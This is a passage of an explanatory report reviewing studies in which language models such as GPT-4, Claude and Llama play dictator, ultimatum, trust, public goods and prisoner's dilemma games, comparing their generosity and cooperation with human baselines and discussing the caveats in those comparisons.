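# Evidence that language models act more prosocially than typical humans

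## The claim, the games and the human baselines

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many observers expect a model trained on human text to reproduce human vices, because people lie, flatter and look after themselves first, and have written about all of this at length. This report calls that expectation the inheritance claim.

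Several experiments suggest that some language models act more prosocially than typical humans. Mei and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play money games that economists use with human volunteers, and found that where its choices differed from the usual human ones, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. Dillion and colleagues found that readers rated moral advice from a later model, GPT-4o, slightly above that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models. In a standard game of cooperation, the most cooperative model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated 71.5% of the time, against a human average of about 37%. The least cooperative, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, cooperated only 1.5% of the time, so the results cannot be explained by language models being kind in general.

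These experiments try to measure prosocial behaviour, which is conduct that benefits others, such as giving, cooperating, trusting or helping, and usually requires some personal sacrifice. Whether models show more of it than people do depends on how developers made the models, what the games measure, and which people the models are compared with.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word or fragment the human author wrote would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model's probabilities come to match the patterns in the text.

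Given a story that begins "He found a wallet on the pavement and", a good base model assigns probabilities to "handed it in" and "kept the cash" roughly in proportion to how often writers continue similar passages in each way. That proportion may differ from the share of people who hand in wallets. Much of the dispute over the inheritance claim is about this gap between what people write and what they do.

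A base model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into a chat model, which answers as an assistant. Developers usually start with demonstrations, which pair a request with a good reply. They then collect preferences from raters, who compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict the raters' picks, and the developers adjust the chat model towards replies that the second model predicts they would prefer. Raters are typically instructed to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers also reward results that a program can check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

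The inheritance claim applies most directly to base models, which have learned only from human text. Most of the experiments use chat models, which can follow a game's instructions, so the results mix what the models learned from human writing with what developers added afterwards.

### Five games

Experimental economists measure selfishness and generosity with a handful of simple games, usually played between strangers for real money. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes the rules of the five that matter most here. A player's endowment is the money or points they start with. A purely selfish player cares only about their own earnings and expects everyone else to do the same.

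In the dictator game, one player decides how to split an endowment with an anonymous partner, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Because the partner cannot retaliate, a gift is hard to explain as caution, so this game is the plainest measure of generosity among the five.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, such as $4 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest; if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who foresees this would offer as little as possible. Real proposers offer much more, partly out of caution. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, write that these offers are commonly explained by both a taste for fairness and a fear that a small offer will be rejected.

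In the trust game, a sender passes part of an endowment to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that amount (usually by three), and the receiver chooses how much to return. If a sender with $10 passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $6, the sender finishes with $11. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this passes nothing, and both miss the gain from the multiplication. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

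The public goods game extends the same tension to a group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares models with people in a version where four players each receive 20 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each player. Each player ends with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute theirs, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. Since players get back only 0.4 of each point they contribute, a selfish player contributes nothing, regardless of what the others do.

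In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Affonso and Bin Tareaf both used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects because defecting earns more points whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Two selfish players who play each other for a known number of rounds also defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

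### What people do in the games

On average, people depart from the selfish prediction in all five games. The averages in the table come from meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments.

| Game | Purely selfish player | Average human result |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gives nothing | Gives about 28% of the endowment |
| Ultimatum | Offers the minimum; accepts any positive offer | Offers about 40%; rejects about 16% of offers |
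| Trust | Sends nothing; returns nothing | Sends about 50%; returns about 37% of the amount available |
| Public goods | Contributes nothing | Contributes about 38% of the endowment |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Defects | Cooperates about 37% of the time |

The ultimatum game figure is among the more reliable of these numbers. Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers, excluding experiments without real money, and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%. Stake size made little difference, and the share offered was less than six percentage points lower at the largest stakes in their data, relative to national income per head, than at the smallest.

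The standard source for the dictator game is Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), which drew on 131 papers. Bin Tareaf takes 28% of the endowment as the average amount humans give. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on the effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it. Human giving also varies greatly with circumstances. In Engel's regression, dictators who had earned their endowment gave about 17 percentage points less than those who had received it, a difference of more than half the 28% average. Recipients whom the experimenters presented as deserving got about 9 points more.

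*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 trust experiments with more than 23,000 participants. The usual human averages, which Bin Tareaf also adopts, are that senders pass on 50% of their money and receivers return 37% of the multiplied amount. In the example above, the average sender passes $5 and gets back $5.55 of the $15, a profit of 55 cents. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 such games by Johnson and Mislin, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in the experimental procedure. For example, people send less when they play against a simulated partner, which matters for studies of models because a model's opponent is often another program.

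The public goods average, which Affonso puts at 37.7%, is the easiest to misuse because human contributions fall over the rounds. Bin Tareaf reports that people contribute about half their endowment in the first round and about 15% in the tenth. A model that contributes half in a single-round game therefore matches what people give in the first round, although it appears well above the 38% in the table.

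Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varies most of all. Affonso gives a meta-analytic mean of approximately 37% for games played once. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found an average of 47.4%, with individual results from 5% to 96.9%. Much of the spread comes from the payoffs. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between games played once, while temptation best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel writes in the World Economic Forum's *What stops us cooperating?* (2019) that cooperation is high wherever the risk is low. There is therefore no single human rate for the prisoner's dilemma, and Bin Tareaf uses a range of 20% to 50%. Affonso's models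 played ten rounds against the same opponent, so their 71.5% is only loosely comparable with the 37% for strangers who meet once.

People in these experiments are not very selfish, so generosity in a model is not by itself evidence against the inheritance claim. A model that copied human conduct faithfully would give away about a quarter of its endowment, offer 40% in the ultimatum game and cooperate in a good share of prisoner's dilemmas. Giving above those levels would need a special explanation, and so would never giving anything.

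### Who the typical human is

An average also may not match what any one person did. Suppose ten dictators have $10 each, and four give nothing, two give $2, one gives $4, two give $5 and one gives the whole $10. Their mean gift is $2.80, their median gift is $2 and their most common gift is zero. A model that gives $3 would exceed the mean by $0.20, the median by $1 and the most common gift by $3. Anyone who claims that a model is more generous than the typical human therefore has to specify which of the three they mean.

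The human baseline depends as much on who took part as on which statistic is used. Researchers recruit mostly where they work, and 64% of the ultimatum results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected came from groups made up mainly of economics and business students. This did not seem to affect ultimatum offers, which did not differ significantly between those groups and others. In the dictator game, however, Engel's regression estimates that students give about ten percentage points less than non-students, and that old people give about 34 points more than younger adults. *Trust games*, by Johnson and Mislin, likewise reports that student receivers send back less. If students make up most of the dictators behind the 28% figure, then ordinary adults give well above 28%, and a model that gives 35% or 40% may be no more generous than they are.

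The pooled results also don't represent the world's population. The United States supplied 28 of the 75 ultimatum results. Average offers in individual studies elsewhere vary widely. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite one of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and one of 51% among 11 participants in Japan. They hesitate to attribute such gaps to national character because most studies sample one city per country. Two research teams compared the United States with Japan in this game and got opposite results about which country's offers were higher. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped all the results by region, responders' behavior differed across regions but proposers' did not.

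Running a game with a thousand people also differs from running it a thousand times with one model. The people have different incomes, upbringings and moods, and each makes their own decision. The model's answers are all drawn from a single set of probabilities. They vary only because the software picks at random among likely continuations, and they may hardly vary at all. In Bin Tareaf's tests of twelve models, Qwen2.5-14B offered an average of 40% in the ultimatum game, and that average was the same to two decimal places in every run. The model passes a test of means against the human figure, but it fails as a stand-in for a population because real proposers make different offers.

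Running the model more times does not solve this. Extra runs measure more precisely how one model responds to one wording of the instructions, much as questioning one person repeatedly would reveal that person's habits but little about their neighbours'. The researcher must choose between treating the model as one player and asking where it falls among human players, or treating its many answers as a simulated population and asking whether their spread matches the human spread. The claim that models behave more prosocially than typical humans fits the first design. In the imaginary group above, a model that gave $5 every time would have given more than seven of the ten people, the same as two, and less than one. This describes the model better than saying it gave 79% more than the mean. Ranking a model this way is often impossible for older experiments because, as Oosterbeek and colleagues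 note, papers usually report the average offer but not how much offers varied.

### Candidate explanations

There are three proposed explanations for cases where models give or cooperate more than people, and more than one may be true. The idealised text explanation is that people write about the conduct they praise or profess more readily than the conduct they practise, so a model trained on their writing learns to imitate people who behave better than real ones. The post-training explanation is that developers and raters later reward considerate and fair-minded replies, and the habit carries over into the games. The test-artifact explanation is that the experiment itself produces the generosity, because the model has nothing to lose, its training text may have included the game and its usual results, and small changes of wording can alter its choice.

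## Games of dividing and entrusting money

Mei, Xie and colleagues made the claim widely known with *A Turing Test* (2023), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions that human players receive, and recorded each model's choices in every role of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma.

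Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, with more in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers could not pay the models, so they asked what the models would do. It is unclear whether giving away hypothetical money counts as generosity. The human choices came from 88,595 people who played the games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab Classroom, an online platform for economics experiments. Most were college or high school students, and more than half of the sessions took place in the United States. Students tend to give less than other adults, so this baseline is probably a little low. Dictators in this sample gave an average of $25.68 out of $100.

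### How GPT-4 played

GPT-4 gave $50 of its $100 in every dictator session. GPT-3.5 gave $35 on average, and its gifts ranged from $20 to $80. Neither model ever kept the whole $100, though many of the human players did.

Mei and colleagues compared the games by pairing each choice with that of a randomly drawn human player and calculating what both sides would earn on average. The table gives the results in dollars.

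| Role | Person's own payoff | Person's partner | GPT-4's own payoff | GPT-4's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 74 | 26 | 50 | 50 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 34 | 35 | 46 | 46 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 35 | 34 | 38 | 40 |
| Trust, sender | 111 | 76 | 108 | 84 |
| Trust, receiver of a $50 transfer | 91 | 109 | 61 | 139 |
| Public goods | 9.04 | 9.04 | 8.39 | 9.69 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 345 | 345 | 205 | 531 |

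GPT-4's partner earned more than a human player's partner in every row, and GPT-4 itself earned less than a human player except in the ultimatum game. But GPT-3.5's partners earned less than a human player's when GPT-3.5 was the proposer in the ultimatum game or the sender in the trust game.

Some of these rows are much better evidence of generosity than others. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 always proposed $50, which about 92% of the human responders would have accepted. Pairs of people lost nearly a third of the money to rejected offers, so GPT-4 earned $12 more than the average human proposer. Even a purely selfish player who knew how these responders behaved would have offered about the same. As a responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1, with a second cluster of answers at $50. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept $1.

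The trust game gives a cleaner result for the receiver, because the receiver has nothing further to gain by returning money. When the sender passes $50, the receiver holds $150. The payoffs in the table imply that people returned about $59, or 39%, close to the 37% in the pooled experiments. GPT-4 returned about $89, or 59%, and GPT-3.5 returned $112.50, or 75%. The models differed less from people as senders. Every dollar sent adds two dollars to the combined payoff, so the totals imply that GPT-4 sent about $46 out of $100, people about $44 and GPT-3.5 about $36. Senders in the pooled experiments pass on half, so GPT-4 was no more trusting than they were.

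In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 76.7% and people 45.1%. Cooperating lowered GPT-4's payoff, since more than half of its human partners defected. When the partner defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated switched to defecting in the second. The models often went back to cooperating later, even if the partner kept defecting. In the public goods game, both models contributed more than people, and GPT-3.5 contributed the most.

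GPT-4's gift as dictator also changed little when the prompt changed. GPT-3.5's average gift rose from $35 to $46 when the researchers asked it to explain its choice, and to $42 when the instructions mentioned a game host who hands over the money. GPT-4 gave $50 in both cases, and it still split the money evenly when told to play a mathematician, a journalist or an investment fund manager. Its answers as an ultimatum responder were less stable, and it mostly accepted $1 when playing a mathematician but mostly demanded $50 when playing a legislator.

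The "Turing test" of the title compares one choice drawn at random from the model's answers with one drawn from the human records, and checks which is more common among people. GPT-4's choice won this comparison more often than a random person's choice did, and GPT-3.5's won less often. A model can pass the test and still be more generous than average, because passing depends on making common choices. An even split is common among people, although their average gift is half that size. GPT-4 did worse than people on the test in the prisoner's dilemma, where most people defect, and as a sender in the trust game, where it generally sent half and people tended towards the extremes.

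Mei and colleagues also gave both models a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and compared the answers with those of 19,719 people. GPT-4 scored close to the human median on most traits, but on agreeableness (being accommodating and cooperative) it scored higher than only 32.4% of people, and GPT-3.5 higher than only 17.2%. GPT-4 therefore described itself as less agreeable than most people do, even though it split every endowment evenly. If it simply gave whichever answer makes the speaker look good, it should have scored high on agreeableness too. The score is somewhat unreliable, though, because GPT-4 failed to give a valid answer to 8.8% of the agreeableness questions, its highest rate for any trait, and the researchers repeated each question until they had 30 valid answers.

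### The weight on one's own payoff

Mei and colleagues also looked for a single rule that would predict the choices in all the games. They scored each outcome with a formula that mixes the two players' earnings:

score = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

The weight b ranges from 0, where only the partner's payoff counts, to 1, where only the player's own payoff counts. At b = 0.5 both payoffs count equally, so the player maximises the sum of the two.

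For each value of the weight b, they calculated the highest average score a player could reach against human partners and measured how far the actual choices fell short. A choice that reaches 80% of the best possible score has a shortfall of 0.2, or 0.04 when squared. They estimated b as the value with the smallest average squared shortfall. The estimated b was 0.5 for both models and about 0.6 for people.

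In a dictator game with $100, giving x dollars scores b × (100 − x) + (1 − b) × x. At b = 0.5 every gift scores 50, whether the dictator keeps everything, splits evenly or gives it all away. At b = 0.6 the score is 60 − 0.2x, which is highest when the dictator gives nothing. No value of b makes an even split the single best choice.

For this reason Mei and colleagues tried a second formula, which takes the square root of each payoff:

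score = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

Taking the square root makes each extra dollar count for less the more a player already has, so uneven splits score lower. The table compares both formulas for a few gifts.

| Gift | Linear, b = 0.5 | Linear, b = 0.6 | Square root, b = 0.5 | Square root, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 36 |
| $25 | 50 | 55 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
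| $31 | 50 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 52.0 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $100 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 16 |

With the square roots, the score is highest when the partner's share divided by the dictator's share equals ((1 − b)/b)². At b = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so each player gets $50. At b = 0.6 it is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, so the partner gets 4/13 of the money, about $31. The $31 illustrates the formula and is not an estimate from the study. The weight that best fitted the human players was more selfish under the square-root formula than under the linear one.

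The dictator game cannot show that GPT-4 weighs both players equally, because at the headline estimate of b = 0.5 the linear formula fits a dictator who keeps all $100 exactly as well as it fits GPT-4. GPT-4's choices in other games fit the rule of maximising the total payoff poorly or not at all. In the trust game, that rule requires the sender to pass on all $100, but GPT-4 sent less than half. In the ultimatum game, the best-fitting weight was 1, which is purely selfish, for both the models and people. The estimate of 0.5 is therefore a rough average over games in which GPT-4 followed different patterns.

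There is stronger evidence that the models put less weight on their own payoff than people did. A second statistical method, applied game by game, estimated significantly lower weights for both models than for people as dictators, as receivers in the trust game, and as players in the prisoner's dilemma, though the gap in the prisoner's dilemma was tiny (0.568 for GPT-4 against 0.572 for people). These results don't explain the pattern, and Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained either model to behave in a particular way in these games.

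### An early model that gave two answers

Two older studies of the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, got very different results from the dictator game. The model is several generations old, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between their results is a reason for caution about relying on a single study.

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to give the models real stakes by paying them in tokens, the units of text that OpenAI sells to its customers. They ran their experiments in December 2022 on text-davinci-003 and three weaker OpenAI models, and told each model that the experimenter would buy a certain number of tokens to use its services.

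The experiment began with a task in which each model could accept or refuse free tokens, with nobody else involved. This helped distinguish later sharing from random answers. Text-davinci-003 took the maximum in 92% of these decisions, and the other three models did so in fewer than 20%. In the dictator game, the model could then pass part of its tokens to another AI model, or their value in money to the experimenter or a charity. The weaker models typically shared 1% or less, most often a single token. Text-davinci-003 shared a median of 29.8% overall, with 32% to 36% going to other models, 23.7% to charity and 22.4% to the human experimenter. Its gifts clustered at nothing and at half, much as human gifts do. It was the most generous of the four models, but only about as generous as people.

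In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) had a person with €10 to divide ask text-davinci-003 how much to send to the other player. They varied the person's age and gender and the randomness of the model's output, and collected nearly 600,000 valid answers across all the tasks in the study. The model advised givers in the dictator game to give €6.44 on average, more than twice what people give. It advised proposers in the ultimatum game to offer €4.13, roughly what people offer.

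Real players do the opposite and offer more in the ultimatum game. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the model's advice did not respond to the risk of rejection. The amounts it suggested did reflect an earlier gift from the recipient.

The same model shared about 22% with a person when it played for tokens and recommended 64% when it advised someone else about euros. This gap of 42 percentage points is much wider than the 24 points between GPT-4 and the human average in Mei and colleagues' dictator game. One figure is a median and the other a mean, but this cannot explain a difference that large. The instructions, the currency and the model's role all changed between the studies, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

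### Wider tests of the dictator game

In a later study described by the Russian news site Rambler, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm had ten models from the United States, China and Russia play the dictator game. The models gave 41% to 68% more than people do. If people give 28% to 30% of the endowment, as Rambler reports, the models gave roughly 40% to 50%.

The researchers also ran a version in which the dictator can take money from the other player. This is a useful check because a model may have learned to answer questions about sharing with a generous number, and the option of taking makes the game look less like a question about sharing. The models took money 29% less often than people did, and took smaller amounts when they took any. GPT-4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen were the most generous, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama came closest to human behaviour.

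Written explanations that used words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality" went with larger gifts, and those that used "rationality" went with smaller ones. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, cautions that models have no preferences or emotions of their own, and prefers to say that their behaviour looks altruistic within the task.

The models' ranking may not be stable. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) compared several families of models in the dictator game and assigned them human-like identities, but this did not make them behave like people. How closely a model matched human behaviour depended heavily on the model and on the wording of the instructions, with no clear pattern.

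### Ultimatum offers at rising stakes

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested whether models offer a smaller share when there is more money to divide. They copied an experiment that Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran in villages in northeast India, where wages were low enough for the researchers to offer stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of pay. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and collected 150 answers from each of ten models in every condition.

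Andersen and colleagues wrote the instructions for this experiment to encourage low offers. They explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the smallest offer will leave the proposer with the most. Human proposers who read this offered 19% on average, less than half of the usual 40%. The models received the same text, plus an instruction to respond as if they were human.

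Five models offered clearly more than the 19% that people offered: GPT-5.1 (45%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (38%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37%), GPT-4o (34%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (28%). GPT-4 (23%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (20%) offered about as much as people. Three models offered much less: Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 (6%), DeepSeek-R1 (4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2%). DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a type that often gives less than others. The paper's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but its list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the exact versions are uncertain.

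The top five models all offered more than the 19% human baseline, but only GPT-5.1 exceeded the 40% that people offer under ordinary instructions, so calling the other four more generous than people depends on the baseline. The push towards low offers seems to have lowered some models' offers too. GPT-4 proposed an even split in all of Mei and colleagues' sessions, while a slightly later version averaged 23% here.

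Polachek and colleagues also gave the models a dictator version with similar instructions, but had no human results for comparison. GPT-4 still gave an average of between 48% and 50% at every stake, even though the instructions stated that the minimum gift would leave it with the most money. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing, and Claude Opus 4.1 never averaged more than about 10%. Five of the ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, the same reversal that Schmidt and colleagues had found in the advice of text-davinci-003. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand that the responder can retaliate. The instructions may also have contributed, since the ultimatum version includes a longer argument for a minimal offer than the dictator version.

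Larger stakes had no consistent effect on the models. Human offers fell from 24% of the money at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000, although only 24 people played at that stake. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers also fell steadily, from 6% to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9% at 20 rupees, 39% at both 200 and 2,000, and 10% at 200,000, with no obvious economic logic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's offers varied very little, and all 300 of its offers at 200 rupees were exactly 40%.

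When the request to respond as a human was repeated near the end of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.1 offered about 21 percentage points more and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 7 points less. The repeated sentence changed Opus 4.1's offers more than a thousandfold increase in the money did.

### Offers above half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with stakes from $10 to $10,000, using plain instructions that did not advise offering the minimum. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Their human baseline is the pooled average offer of just over 40% of the stake, and the most common human offer is half.

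Two small models offered much more than that on average. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), offered 67.9%, and Mistral 7B, with 7 billion, offered 62.3%. The table compares their results with those of the stakes study.

| Study | Human offer | Models that offered more | About the same | Models that offered less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polachek and colleagues | 19% | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.1 | Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
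| Araujo and Uhlig | Just over 40% | Llama 3.2 3B (68%), Mistral 7B (62%) | Llama 3.3 70B (44%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (33%), Gemma 3 27B (23%), GPT-5 mini (7.5%) |

A result for one model is weak evidence about other models from the same company. GPT-5.1 offered 45% even though its instructions recommended the minimum, while GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% without that recommendation.

The larger Llama model offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended about 20% when it advised a person. It did not behave much like the average human proposer in either role, although its overall average of 44% was similar to a human's. DeepSeek's model, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also gave away less when they advised a person than when they played for themselves. One would expect this if the models treat money as worth little to an AI and worth something to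 a human user, but Araujo and Uhlig did not test that explanation.

Offering more than half is hard to justify as strategy, since nearly everyone accepts an even split. The models' explanations suggest that many of these offers came from an exaggerated fear of rejection. Mistral, advising a person who had $10 to divide with an AI, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. Some explanations also got the theory wrong, such as by calling the ultimatum game zero-sum or claiming that a very generous split is an equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show what produced its answer. Still, errors like these in the two smallest of the six models make confusion at least as likely an explanation as kindness.

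Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human preferences made the generous models too polite. But they did not compare any model before and after that training, and GPT-5 mini is also a post-trained assistant. If human responders reject anything under 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, GPT-5 mini's low offers lost it about 60% of the payoff it could have earned when it played for itself against a person.

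## Games of cooperation, and how results differ between models

In the dictator game, givers know how much they are giving up. Cooperation is riskier because the payoff depends on what the other player does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, so different strategies can produce the same rate of cooperation. A player who cooperates in half the rounds may be choosing at random, or may cooperate with all partners who cooperate back and no others.

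### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with partners who cooperate and defecting against partners who defect. The best-known version is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies their partner's previous move. It won the tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs in 1980. Grim trigger is a harsher version, in which a player cooperates until their partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the game.

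The table gives the points a player earns over ten rounds with the payoffs described earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects).

| Player's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner defects once, then cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
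| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 30 | 45 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 46 | 10 |

A player who always cooperates earns nothing against a constant defector, who collects 50 points. Against tit-for-tat, the same defector wins only the first round and earns 14 points, while a player who always cooperates earns 30. Cooperating with everyone is therefore a poor policy even for a player who cares about the group, because it rewards defection.

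Forgiveness matters when the partner defects only once. Tit-for-tat defects in the next round and then returns to cooperation, and both players finish with 29. Grim trigger defects for nine rounds against a partner who has gone back to cooperating, and finishes with 45 while the partner gets 5.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) summarises research showing that people most often play simple strategies such as always defecting, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. When a game is likely to end soon and the temptation to defect is large, 70% to 90% of human strategies look most like always defecting. When the game is likely to last and the temptation is smaller, people forgive more and tit-for-tat becomes more common.

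### Repeated games with earlier models

Fontana and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a program that cooperated at random. The program's probability of cooperating was fixed within each game, and the researchers varied it from 0 to 1 across games. They repeated each game 100 times and told the models to earn as many points as possible in the long run. They also quizzed the models about the payoffs, past rounds and running totals. The models answered most questions correctly 80% to 100% of the time, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain their behavior.

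Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and they rarely retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless its opponent always cooperated, which Fontana and colleagues considered closer to human play.

The generosity of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because they played against random programs. A random program's moves don't depend on what the model does, so forgiving a defection can't make it cooperate more. With the payoffs in the table above, a player facing a program that cooperates 80% of the time earns an average of 2.4 points per round by cooperating and 4.2 by defecting. A model that kept cooperating was either generously accepting a lower score or failing to notice that its opponent wasn't responding. The human comparison also came from earlier experiments,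 in which people mostly played each other.

GPT-4 looked much less forgiving in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). The researchers had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. They labelled the two options F and J to avoid loaded words, and removed the randomness from the models' answers. When one program defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

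This result held when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options and when they counted the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most against such a partner, as the table shows. But GPT-4's refusal to forgive depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating from the third round. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes.

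In Mei and colleagues' games, by contrast, GPT-4 often went back to cooperating after retaliating. The two experiments differed in their instructions, their opponents and how random the answers were. Together they suggest that GPT-4 usually retaliated, but that whether it then resumed cooperating depended on the set-up.

Models may sometimes fail to cooperate because they lack skill. Akata and colleagues also used a game in which two players prefer different options but earn nothing unless they choose the same one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a program that alternated between the options, but it did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

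By mid-2024, the leading models of five developers all cooperated more than people in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Mei and colleagues had used. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 50 answers from each model. Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated every time, GPT-4o 94% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60% of the time, while 45% of people cooperated. In the public goods game, however, most of these models contributed half their money, about what people contribute in a first round.

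People cooperate less with strangers they will not meet again, and a model that copied human behaviour should do the same. Gao and Raffo (2026) tested this with five small open models over 100 rounds in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. They compared the models with people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the partner kept changing. They called the options blue and yellow, and asked the models to choose as a human would and to maximise their own points.

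| Player | Same partner throughout | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

Qwen, Gemma and Falcon cooperated at nearly the same rate whether or not they would meet their partner again, so their cooperation looks more like a default answer than a response to the prospect of future rounds. Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when its partners changed. The study, by Gao and Raffo of a US high school, was small and tested old models. It also cannot show whether the most cooperative models would let others exploit them. Qwen, for example, earned exactly 300 points, which means that its partner cooperated in every round too.

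### Twenty-five models compared

The agreement among leading models in 2024 did not last. In April 2026, Affonso tested models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Four were versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, and three were public goods games. The other three involved a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when it is not crowded.

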